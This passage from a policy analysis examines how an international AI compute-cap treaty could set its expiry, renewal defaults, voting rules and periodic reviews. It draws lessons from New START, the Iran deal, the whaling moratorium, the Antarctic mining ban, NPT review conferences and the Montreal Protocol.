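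The United States and Russia extended New START by the full five years allowed. The Biden administration announced the extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, as Tandon (2021) reported in *U.S. Extends New START Nuclear Treaty With Russia as Rifts Rise*. Joe Biden had been president for two weeks, but the extension was quick to arrange in Washington because the Senate had approved the option along with the original treaty. A further extension would have required changing the treaty, and both countries would have had to ratify the change.

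Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing hostile American policy and alleged breaches, and inspections did not resume. According to the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), Russia promised to respect the numerical limits until the treaty's last day, and the United States announced that it would do the same. The limits therefore stayed in place for three years after much of the verification had ended.

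In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for one more year if the United States would too. The offer did not include verification. President Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* reports that he told The New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Moscow declared that neither side was bound any longer.

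Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Those six months ended in August without a new treaty. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

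An expiry date can prompt governments to negotiate a replacement. When the original START treaty expired in December 2009, the United States and Russia were already negotiating New START, and they pledged to keep to the spirit of the old treaty until the new one was ready. The gap lasted fourteen months and did little harm. When New START expired in 2026, it had no successor. Its limits lapsed without anyone having to vote against them or defend ending them, even though both presidents had spoken well of keeping them for another year. If the treaty had continued by default, one of the governments would have had to announce its withdrawal to end it.

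### The Iran nuclear deal's sunsets and snapback

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political agreement rather than a treaty, but UN Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed it and gave legal force to some of its terms. Its limits had separate sunset clauses, so they would end at different times.

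| Restriction on Iran | Length under the deal or the resolution |
|---|---|
| UN limits on conventional arms transfers | 5 years |
| UN limits on ballistic missile activity | 8 years |
| Cap of 5,060 operating centrifuges at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment no higher than 3.67%, with a stockpile of at most 300 kg | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

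The order was sensible because inspectors would keep watching for years after the production limits ended, giving other governments some warning if Iran moved towards a bomb. But the limits were set to end on fixed dates, and a government that distrusted Iran could object that they would end whatever Iran's intentions were by then. President Trump called the sunset provisions unacceptable when he took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits, both of which should have lasted until about 2031, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

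Under the "snapback" clause of the Iran nuclear deal, any participant could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to perform its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return automatically after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but under this clause any permanent member could bring back the old ones by vetoing that resolution.

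The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, but most of the Security Council said the US had given up that right by leaving the nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed, with four votes out of fifteen. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as unlawful.

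The Europeans chose that date because their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. The process took 30 days, so they had to give notice by about 18 September or lose the power for good. A government with such a power has a reason to use it before the deadline, even if a few more months of talks might achieve more. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting the power to reimpose limits last several years longer than the limits.

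Sanctions are also much easier to restore than a cap on AI training, because a government can freeze a bank account again but can't undo a training run that finished while the cap was not in force.

### The last-period problem

A known end date can weaken a treaty well before it expires, even if both sides comply for years. The reasoning comes from game theory.

Every year, Norland and its main rival each decide whether to comply with the cap or race in secret. The table gives Norland's payoffs, and the rival's payoffs mirror them.

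| | Rival complies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Norland complies | 3 | 0 |
| Norland races | 5 | 1 |

Each state learns the other's choice only at the end of the year. If either breaks the treaty, or if the treaty ends, both race in every later year. A payoff next year counts for 0.9 of the same payoff this year (the discount factor). Both states know all of this. A breach rules out renewal, but nothing else they do affects the chance of it.

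Suppose the treaty is certain to expire at the end of 2032. In that last year, Norland has no future cooperation to protect. Racing gives it 5 instead of 3 if its rival complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So Norland races, and its rival does too, for the same reason. Both can foresee this in 2031, and complying then can't prevent the race in 2032, so they race in 2031 too. The same argument applies to every earlier year back to 2028. Both states end up with 1 a year when they could have had 3.

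A chance of renewal can stop the unravelling. Suppose that at the end of 2032 the parties will hold a single vote, which makes the treaty permanent with probability p and otherwise ends it. If Norland breaks the treaty in 2032, it gets 5 that year and then 1 a year forever, which is worth 9 after discounting, for a total of 14. If it complies, it gets 3, followed by a permanent treaty worth 27 or a permanent race worth 9. Complying is at least as good when

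3 + 27p + 9(1 − p) ≥ 14,

which requires p to be at least 1/9, or about 11%.

Repeated votes are harder to survive, because winning one secures only one more year. If every year ends in a vote with the same chance p of renewal, call the value of complying V. Then

V = 3 + 0.9 × [pV + 10(1 − p)],

where 10 is the value of racing forever from the following year. Norland complies if V is at least 14, and this requires p to be at least 5/9, or about 56%. Terms of several years fall between these two cases. In the year before each vote, when the temptation is greatest, Norland needs the following chance of renewal.

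| How often the parties vote | Lowest chance of renewal at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| Every year | 56% |
| Every 2 years | 40% |
| Every 5 years | 23% |
| Every 10 years | 16% |
| Once, with a permanent treaty if they renew | 11% |

The percentages depend heavily on the payoffs. If secret racing paid 9 instead of 5, the threshold before a single vote would rise from 11% to 33%. If it paid more than 21, Norland would cheat even if renewal were certain. A government might well value racing that highly if it expected one year's lead in AI to give it lasting dominance. Changing the date of the vote would not help then, but faster detection would, because a breach that inspectors catch within a month brings much less than a year's advantage.

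Full unravelling is also too pessimistic a forecast. People who play such games in laboratories usually cooperate for a while and stop near the end. After 2021, the United States and Russia knew that New START would probably end in February 2026, yet both said they would keep to its limits until then. But a few hundred extra warheads would have brought little advantage to a country that already had more than a thousand, whereas a successful secret AI project might bring a great deal.

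The problem disappears if governments believe that racing is likely enough to ruin them. Suppose each state that races in a given year has a chance q of causing a disaster that lowers every state's payoff by 100. Racing while the rival complies is then worth 5 − 100q to Norland. If q exceeds 2%, that is less than the 3 it gets from complying. If the rival is already racing, Norland would gain 1 by joining in but would add almost q to the chance of disaster, so at 2% it still does better to stay out. This holds in every year of the treaty, including the last, and would hold with no treaty at all.

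A risk of 2% a year adds up to about 10% over five years, close to the extinction risk estimate that MIRI relies on. Two governments that accepted that estimate would have little trouble with end dates. The treaty's default at the end of its term matters most when at least one major government thinks the risk is well below that, or expects the danger to come only from other countries' projects.

### Preparing for the end while the treaty lasts

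While the limits still apply, a state or company can prepare to benefit from the treaty's expiry without breaking the treaty. Finke warns that the parties might have to amend the limits to cover such preparations, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

Much of this preparation would be legal under a treaty like the MIRI agreement. Suppose a company uses 100,000 registered H100 chips to serve its existing models. Inspectors would see every chip and find no violation. At 16-bit precision and half their peak speed, the chips perform about 5 × 10^19 operations per second. If the cap lapsed, the company could switch them to training and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the old cap, in a little over three weeks.

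Rival governments would see the chips too. If they concluded that a race was coming, they would prepare as well, and renewal would become less likely because everyone had spent money expecting it to fail. In the game above, a lower chance of renewal also makes an outright breach more attractive.

The parties could decide whether to renew a year before the term ends, so that companies know early whether preparing for expiry is worthwhile. This works well if they renew. If they don't, both sides know the final year is the last, and in the game neither has any reason to comply during it. It would be better to decide early but keep the cap in force for some time after a refusal, with tighter inspection and a freeze on new large clusters. Those measures would not remove the incentive to cheat in the last year, but they would make cheating slower and easier to catch.

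### What Finke's recommendation leaves open

If the parties to Finke's five-year agreement cannot agree on the relaxation conditions that its new organisation proposes, they "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it". Finke does not say what happens if they agree on none of these.

For example, in 2033 six of the ten states might accept the proposed conditions, while three want stricter ones and Norland wants the treaty to end. If every decision needs the agreement of all ten, as Finke's main version seems to assume, then the conditions, the extension and the termination all fail, and it is unclear whether the cap is still in force the next day.

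Finke writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", which suggests that the cap lapses then. But Finke also lists termination as a choice for the parties, which they would not need to make if the cap lapsed automatically. This suggests that the limits continue until the parties agree to end them. If Norland began a run of 10^26 FLOP after the five years, its lawyers would use the first reading to argue that the run was legal, and the other nine parties would use the second to call it a material breach.

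Either reading would also distort the five years of work before the vote. If the treaty lapses, Norland can get what it wants by rejecting both the conditions and the extension, so it has little reason to help the new organisation succeed. If the treaty continues, the three cautious states can keep the cap indefinitely by rejecting every set of conditions, and Norland has in effect signed a treaty with no end date. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of states approve the conditions if unanimity looks too hard to reach. This makes deadlock less likely, but the group could still fail to agree.

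The two-year extension only postpones the question to 2035. If it can be used only once and the parties still have no conditions by then, the treaty is certain to expire, and that certainty causes compliance to unravel. With the payoffs used earlier, complying in the final year would make sense only if each side saw at least an 11% chance that a lasting agreement would follow.

The treaty could settle the matter with one more sentence, providing that if the parties reach no decision, the cap continues for two years at a time until they adopt relaxation conditions or vote to end the treaty. Bunn proposed a similar rule for the NPT, but with much longer terms. Norland would still have a scheduled chance to argue for ending the limits, but it could no longer end them for everyone by refusing to vote.

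Some states would refuse to sign a treaty on those terms, and others would ask for an easier exit in return. Continuing by default could also keep the limits in place after they stop being useful. On the growth figures used earlier, two unnecessary years of limits would leave the economy about 2% smaller than it would otherwise be. An accidental lapse could do far more harm, because a developer could finish a large training run before states negotiated the cap's return.

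## Who votes to renew or end the treaty

After drafters choose a default outcome, they still have to decide how many governments must agree to change it. Suppose the treaty has grown from ten parties to sixty, each with one vote, and Norland is still one of them.

### Majority, three-quarters and consensus

Under a simple majority, a motion needs 31 votes, so 30 states can block it. Under a three-quarters rule, it needs 45 votes, so 16 states can block it. Under consensus, it passes only if no state objects, so Norland can block it alone.

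A high voting threshold makes the treaty harder to end if the motion is to end it, but harder to keep if the motion is to renew it. The table shows how many of the sixty governments must support the treaty for it to stay in force under each kind of vote.

| Rule | Supporters needed if the vote is to end the treaty | Supporters needed if the vote is to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 30 | 31 |
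| Three-quarters | 16 | 45 |
| Consensus | 1 | 60 |

Under a simple majority, it hardly matters whether states vote on renewing the treaty or on ending it, as long as every state votes. It matters a great deal under a three-quarters majority, because a treaty with only 20 supporters would survive a motion to end it, while one with 44 would fail to win renewal.

Even under a simple majority, abstentions can make the outcome depend on whether the vote is to renew the treaty or to end it. Suppose 28 governments want to keep the treaty, 22 want to end it and ten abstain, so neither side has the 31 votes needed for a majority. The treaty lapses if renewal requires a majority, but continues if ending it does. Many treaties count only the states that vote, which avoids this problem but makes turnout important. If 48 states vote, a three-quarters majority is 36, so 13 states can block a decision.

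Other rules give some states more say than others. The treaty can let a small council decide on behalf of everyone, or it can require a majority that includes certain named states. If a motion needed 31 votes, including those of the United States and China, either country could block it alone, as could any 30 of the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has never been amended, requires a majority of this kind for an amendment. The majority must include all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

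### What the two MIRI texts would allow

Neither MIRI text provides for a vote to end the treaty. Governments that wanted to lift the ban would have to amend the text or change the cap, and the rules for doing so differ greatly between the two versions.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a conference of all the parties set overall policy and leaves most of the governing to a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the conference elects the other ten for two-year terms, with a fair spread across regions. Each council member has one vote, and none has a veto.

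The parties consider an amendment only if at least a third of them support doing so, and any party can then block it. If the treaty had 60 parties, 20 could put an amendment ending it on the agenda. Any party, including a state with no AI chips, could then keep the treaty in force by rejecting the amendment, even if the other 59 supported it.

The cap is much easier to change. The treaty's technical staff can propose a new threshold, and if the council does not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The drafters defend their strict amendment rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax thresholds, but the rule does not cover thresholds.

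A council majority could therefore raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP, and the treaty would stay in force while restraining almost no one. Opponents could argue that so large a change alters the treaty's purpose and needs an amendment. They would have to take that complaint to the Executive Council, where the majority that raised the cap would judge its own decision. The main safeguard is that a proposal to change the cap has to come from the technical staff, and replacing their Director-General takes a two-thirds vote.

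In the later MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues replaced this body with a council that begins with the United States and China, can admit more members later, and acts only by consensus. They want decision-making to reflect which countries lead in AI, and they expect the agreement to adapt faster if only a few states can modify it. Any party may recommend an amendment, but the council can ignore it, and whatever the council agrees on takes effect for all parties.

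The United States and China could thus lift the ban together, and either could block the other from lifting it. If both decided in 2034 that the limits were no longer needed, they could raise the cap or rewrite the duration clause without a vote from the other 58 parties. They would also have a good reason to prefer amendment to withdrawal, because a state that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters, while the two could keep theirs if they amended the agreement.

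The consensus rule also makes the limits hard to tighten. The head of the technical body can lower the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both council members approve it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and one member refused to approve a lower cap for two years, a training run at the cap could then produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start of that period.

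| | MIRI treaty draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can raise the cap | A majority of the council members voting | The United States and China together |
| Who can stop a rise in the cap | Eight members, if all 15 vote | Either country |
| Who can end the treaty by amendment | All the parties, with none objecting | The United States and China together |
| Who can stop it from ending | Any party | Either country |

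Each state that joined the smaller council would add another veto. If lifting the ban has become safe and each member has a 90% chance of agreeing to it, the council would lift the ban 81% of the time with two members, 59% with five and 35% with ten. If lifting it is unsafe and each member has a 30% chance of wanting to do so anyway, a council of two would lift it 9% of the time, and a council of five only 0.2% of the time. A larger council is therefore less likely to lift the ban recklessly, but more likely to keep it after it is no longer needed. Both effects would be weaker in practice, because these figures assume that governments judge independently, when allies often make the same mistakes.

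### The commercial whaling moratorium

The moratorium on commercial whaling has been in effect for forty years, although its text called for a review by 1990. Ending it requires a three-quarters vote, which has kept it in place even though a large minority of member countries, and once a bare majority, wanted to end it.

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) gives each member government one vote in the International Whaling Commission. The Commission takes most decisions by a simple majority of those voting, but it needs three-quarters to change the Schedule, the part of the treaty that contains the catch limits. A government that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change, and if one government objects, the others get at least another 90 days to object too.

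In 1972 the International Whaling Commission had 14 members and rejected a call for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. By 1982 many states that did no whaling had joined. With 37 members present that year, the Commission voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. IWMC, a group that favours whaling, attributes the decision to the majority that anti-whaling countries had built up.

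Paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) applies the zero limits to those seasons "and thereafter". The Commission had to assess the effects on whale stocks and "consider modification" of the ban by 1990. It did not have to reach a decision, and without one the ban would continue.

In 1992, two years after the deadline, 16 of the 28 members present backed a monitoring scheme within which the Commission could later set quotas. Eleven abstained, and only Norway voted against, because it wanted the moratorium to end immediately (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The Commission later accepted its scientists' method for calculating safe catches. But according to the International Whaling Commission (1999), it would not consider limits above zero until other work, including an inspection system, was complete.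 The members never agreed on an inspection system. Meanwhile, keeping the ban took very little effort. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998) kept the zero limits and changed only the dates of the seasons.

In 2006, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 to declare that the whaling moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because lifting the ban required three-quarters of the votes, or 49 of the 65 cast. Imposing the ban had required the same majority. When the threshold is three-quarters in both directions, the status quo tends to persist as long as support for the ban is between a quarter and three-quarters.

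Governments that lost the 1982 vote on a moratorium on commercial whaling found several ways around it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, so the moratorium did not bind them. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan withdrew its own in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It went on killing hundreds of whales a year under an article that lets governments issue research permits. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland had not objected, so it left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium, despite protests from eighteen governments.

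In September 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have let whaling and anti-whaling states coexist in the Commission, which rejected it by 41 votes to 27. That December Japan announced that it would leave. The government complained in *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2018) that the Commission had never properly considered modifying the moratorium, though it was legally obliged to do so by 1990. Japan left at the end of June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, so its exit reduced some of the pressure on whales there.

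The latest attempt to reopen the question failed in October 2026. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that included a path back to commercial hunting, but Grenada withdrew it on the last day of the meeting. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially. According to OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, its commissioner was asked in 2024 about a possible deal with Japan, pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades, and asked, "Is that wrong?"

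At the same meeting, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Greenpeace noted that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, had not attended. The three-quarters rule that has kept the whaling moratorium in place also lets just over a quarter of voters block new protections.

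The moratorium has still greatly reduced whaling. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986, or about 1,150 a year. Before the ban, the limit for minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere alone was 7,072 in one season, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*.

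An AI treaty could not safely include the objection procedure that made this compromise possible. Under its objection to the whaling moratorium, Norway can kill several hundred whales a year, and other countries' restraint still saves many more. But a single state exempt from the compute cap could build the system everyone else had agreed not to build. Members of an AI treaty who lost a vote would therefore have to comply or leave.

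### The Antarctic mining ban

The Antarctic ban on mining has very demanding voting rules, but states can withdraw if those rules produce a deadlock. Article 7 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research, and the ban has no end date.

The ban replaced a 1988 convention that would have allowed mining under controls. Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign that convention, and in August France joined it in calling for a ban. The other governments later agreed and adopted the Protocol in October 1991.

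Antarctica's mining ban does not expire in 2048, but the voting rule for lifting it changes that year. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the supposed expiry a common misconception. Until 2048, lifting the ban requires the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, the states that take part in governing Antarctica. From then on, fifty years after the Protocol entered into force, any one of them may call a review conference.

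A review conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991, according to Article 25 in Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*. There were 26 such states, so an amendment needs 20 of their votes and seven of them can block it.

An adopted amendment lifts the ban only if three-quarters of the consultative parties ratify it, including all 26 of the original group, and a binding legal regime for controlling mining is in force. Any of the 26 can therefore keep the ban in place by refusing to ratify.

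In April 1991 negotiators had agreed that any change would need the consent of every consultative party, but the United States insisted on a way around a permanent veto. The final text allows any party to give notice if an amendment has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, and to leave the Protocol two years after giving notice. If a conference voted in 2049 to allow mining and one of the 26 refused to ratify, any other party could give notice from 2052 and be free of the ban by 2054.

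This clause gives a single state that opposes ending the ban a reason to negotiate, because that state can stop the ban from ending for everyone but can't hold the other parties to it forever. A state that dislikes the ban can't use the clause on its own, since a conference must first adopt an amendment, and seven of the original states can block that.

Copying the clause into an AI treaty would carry a serious risk. If most parties voted to lift the cap and one government refused to ratify because it correctly believed that development was still dangerous, the other AI powers could wait out the delay and leave. Under the Antarctic timetable, the veto would delay them by five years at most, though that might be enough time to produce better evidence. Nobody has yet tested the clause, and the ban has never faced pressure from a large industry already at work in Antarctica.

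### Whether a majority should decide

The best argument for majority voting is that no single government can block renewal to extract concessions, as Norland could when renewal needed all ten votes. The problem is worse with several holdouts. Suppose that renewal would benefit 50 of the 60 parties by 2 each and leave the other ten worse off by 3 each. Under consensus, the fifty could compensate the ten and still have 70 left, but each of the ten could demand most of that 70 for its vote, and their combined demands could easily exceed what the fifty were willing to pay. Under a simple majority or a three-quarters rule, the fifty would not need any of those votes.

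Most states have no AI industry to lose. If eight of the sixty parties have one, the other 52 can outvote them even if decisions require a three-quarters majority. The 52 would still give up some benefits of better AI, such as new medicines, but the eight would bear most of the loss of profits and military advantage. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their economic and security interests. Those states might refuse to sign a treaty that lets others prolong the ban against their will, or they might sign and then leave after losing a vote.

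Leaving the decision to the AI powers alone would be just as hard to justify. A catastrophe would kill people in the other 52 countries too, and the governments with the most to gain from racing may be the worst judges of whether it is safe.

Giving every state one vote also rewards whichever side recruits more members. Suppose 25 of the 60 parties want to lift the ban. Under a simple majority, they need only 11 new members who will vote with them, but under a three-quarters rule they need 80, more than half the countries still outside the treaty. The growth of the Whaling Commission before 1982 suggests that a determined campaign can still change the balance, particularly when the organisation starts small.

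A better rule would require 45 of the 60 votes to lift an AI moratorium, including those of the United States and China. Neither country could then lose the cap's protection against its will, and the two could not abolish the cap for everyone unless 43 other governments agreed. The MIRI agreement lacks the second protection, and the council majority in the MIRI treaty draft provides neither.

A list of named states will go out of date. The 26 states with special weight in decisions about Antarctica will still have it in 2048, even if their interests there have changed. By 2040 the country with the second-largest AI industry might be one that nobody thought to name in 2028.

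Drafters could instead require that the states voting to lift the ban hold at least half of the computing power recorded in the treaty's chip register. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, originally had a similar test. Parties could tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote if the states in favour accounted for at least half of the total consumption of those chemicals. A test based on computing power, though, would encourage governments to buy more chips to gain influence, which would make a breakdown of the treaty more dangerous.

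Tightening the cap should take fewer votes than lifting it, because better algorithms weaken the cap every year that governments fail to act. A simple majority might be enough, as it would have been for the South Atlantic sanctuary. But if that majority must include the United States and China, either country can block a reduction and let the cap weaken. If their approval isn't required, either might leave the treaty after losing a vote. One compromise would be to let emergency reductions last a year before both countries have to approve them, instead of the thirty days in the MIRI texts.

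## How periodic reviews would work

A review conference is a scheduled meeting where the parties judge how their treaty is working. An AI moratorium would depend on reviews more than most treaties do, because better algorithms weaken the compute cap each year unless the parties lower it.

### The steps of a review

Suppose the sixty-party treaty reaches its first review in 2031, three years after it took effect.

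The safest way to ensure that a review conference is called is to set its date in the treaty, as the MIRI treaty draft does. Its parties would meet in Geneva three years after the treaty enters into force and every three years after that. Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has them meet at least once a year. The MIRI agreement, like the MIRI treaty draft, sets a three-year interval, but it leaves the Executive Council to convene the conference, and the council acts only by consensus. The United States or China could therefore hold up the arrangements to avoid an awkward review, and the other 58 parties would have no way under the article to call the meeting themselves.

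Under both MIRI texts, the treaty's technical staff gather evidence next, and they may test any model that a developer has trained within the limits. The tests show how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of computation. Suppose a declared run in 2029 needs 9 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a run in 2031 reaches the same score with 10^23. Training methods have then become nine times as efficient in two years, or three times as efficient each year. Staff would also have to retest old models, because a new way of prompting can make an existing model much better at some tasks without further training, as Scher and colleagues point out.

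These tests would measure progress only in permitted methods, because the MIRI agreement limits runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. A secret group with a better method would not declare its runs, so reviewers would need other evidence of its progress, such as intelligence reports, interviews with researchers and tips from whistleblowers, all of which the agreement provides for.

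In both MIRI texts, the technical staff choose the test methods and run the tests themselves, at their own facilities or on monitored chips. This is sensible because a developer that wanted the cap to stay where it was would have a reason to make its models look weak. But most governments might see only a summary of the results. The MIRI agreement entitles the United States and China to everything the technical body learns. Other parties get the details only if the director-general, who heads that body, thinks sharing them may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Norland could therefore have to judge whether the cap is still safe without having seen the evidence.

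The drafts differ most in what happens after that.

| | Reviews | Who can change the cap | If the review conference deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft | At least yearly | An agency that the parties have yet to create | The agency, if it exists, can still change the cap |
| MIRI treaty draft | Every three years, with an ordinary conference every year | A council majority, on a proposal from the technical staff | The council can still change the cap |
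| MIRI agreement | Every three years | The United States and China together | The two countries can still change the cap |

Miotti's yearly conference would review the cap and discuss changes to it, but a separate article gives an international agency the power to adjust the cap. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. If those talks were still going on in 2031, the sixty governments could agree that the cap was too high but have no clear authority to lower it. The articles on the conference also set no voting rule.

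In the MIRI texts, the article that creates the conference requires it to review how the treaty is operating every three years, but gives it no power to decide anything. The cap does not depend on the conference, so a deadlock would do little damage, but even a successful conference might achieve little. The notes in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies cite the reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a way for a treaty to adapt when it is hard to amend, though the recent record of those reviews is poor.

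### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's reviews

The NPT's members review the treaty every five years and must unanimously approve any final document. They last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

Three review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in a row have failed to reach agreement. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the third failure. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early to leave more time for bargaining, and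 Elbahtimy credits this with bringing the parties remarkably close to agreement.

To get that close, Viet shortened the text from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what he removed or weakened, including language on a successor to New START, on no first use of nuclear weapons and on the growth of arsenals. He also removed all references to North Korea's nuclear programme. The main remaining obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, but Iran refused to accept it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus, and he never put the document to the conference.

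The failed draft would also have reformed the reviews by setting aside time at the next conference for members to question the nuclear powers about their own progress reports. The United States, with Japan's support, proposed adopting the section on the review process separately, but Russia and China opposed splitting the package. The next conference is in 2031, so at least 21 years will pass between agreed final documents.

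Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that reviews should not focus on such issues. An AI treaty would have its own regional issues, such as Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. China would object to almost any wording that treated Taiwan as a state. If the cap could change only as part of a final document that every party accepted, a dispute over one sentence about Taiwan could block changes to the cap for years. The parties should be able to adopt each decision separately, so that a decision on the cap does not have to wait for a political declaration.

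The NPT has survived its failed reviews because its members' obligations continue without them, a point Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made after the 2026 conference. The failures have damaged the treaty's credibility, but its central ban on acquiring nuclear weapons means the same today as it did in 1970. A compute cap, by contrast, becomes less restrictive as training becomes more efficient. If members of an AI treaty could change its cap only at conferences held every three years, and three in a row failed, the cap would go at least twelve years without an update. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run at the cap would by then produce a model that would have needed about 530,000 times as much computation when the cap was set.

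### The Montreal Protocol's panels and adjustments

The Montreal Protocol has a review process that changes its limits. Under a clause set out in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 6*, the parties must assess the limits at least every four years against current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts and decide the panels' membership and instructions. The panels then have a year to report. *Assessment Panels* lists three: one on the science of ozone depletion, one on its environmental effects, and one on substitutes for the banned chemicals and their costs. The third also publishes a progress report every year, so governments do not have to wait four years to learn that a substitute has become available.

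Governments can then change the numbers in the treaty through what the Protocol calls an adjustment. Under Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. They must first try for consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change, provided that it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after official notice goes out. Adjustments take effect automatically, whereas amendments, which the parties need to make changes such as adding new chemicals, take effect only once enough governments have ratified them, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin explains.

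Adjustments can be small or large. In 1995, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, governments replaced the figure 3.1 with 2.8 in the formula that limits HCFCs, which are substitutes for chemicals that do more harm to the ozone layer. The original 1987 text would only have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but after adjustments in 1990 and 1992, developed countries had to stop using them almost entirely by 1996. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists 14 sets of adjustments, which the parties adopted at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

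The voting rule probably helped even if nobody ever called a vote. A government has little to gain from holding out if it knows the others can go ahead without it, whereas at an NPT review every government knows that its objection alone will block agreement.

The Protocol's task was also easier than an AI treaty's would be. Some chemical companies stood to gain from tighter limits because they could sell the substitutes, whereas AI companies have no substitute for frontier models to sell. Governments could also measure the restricted chemicals in tonnes, while the danger of a training run depends on methods that developers keep secret.

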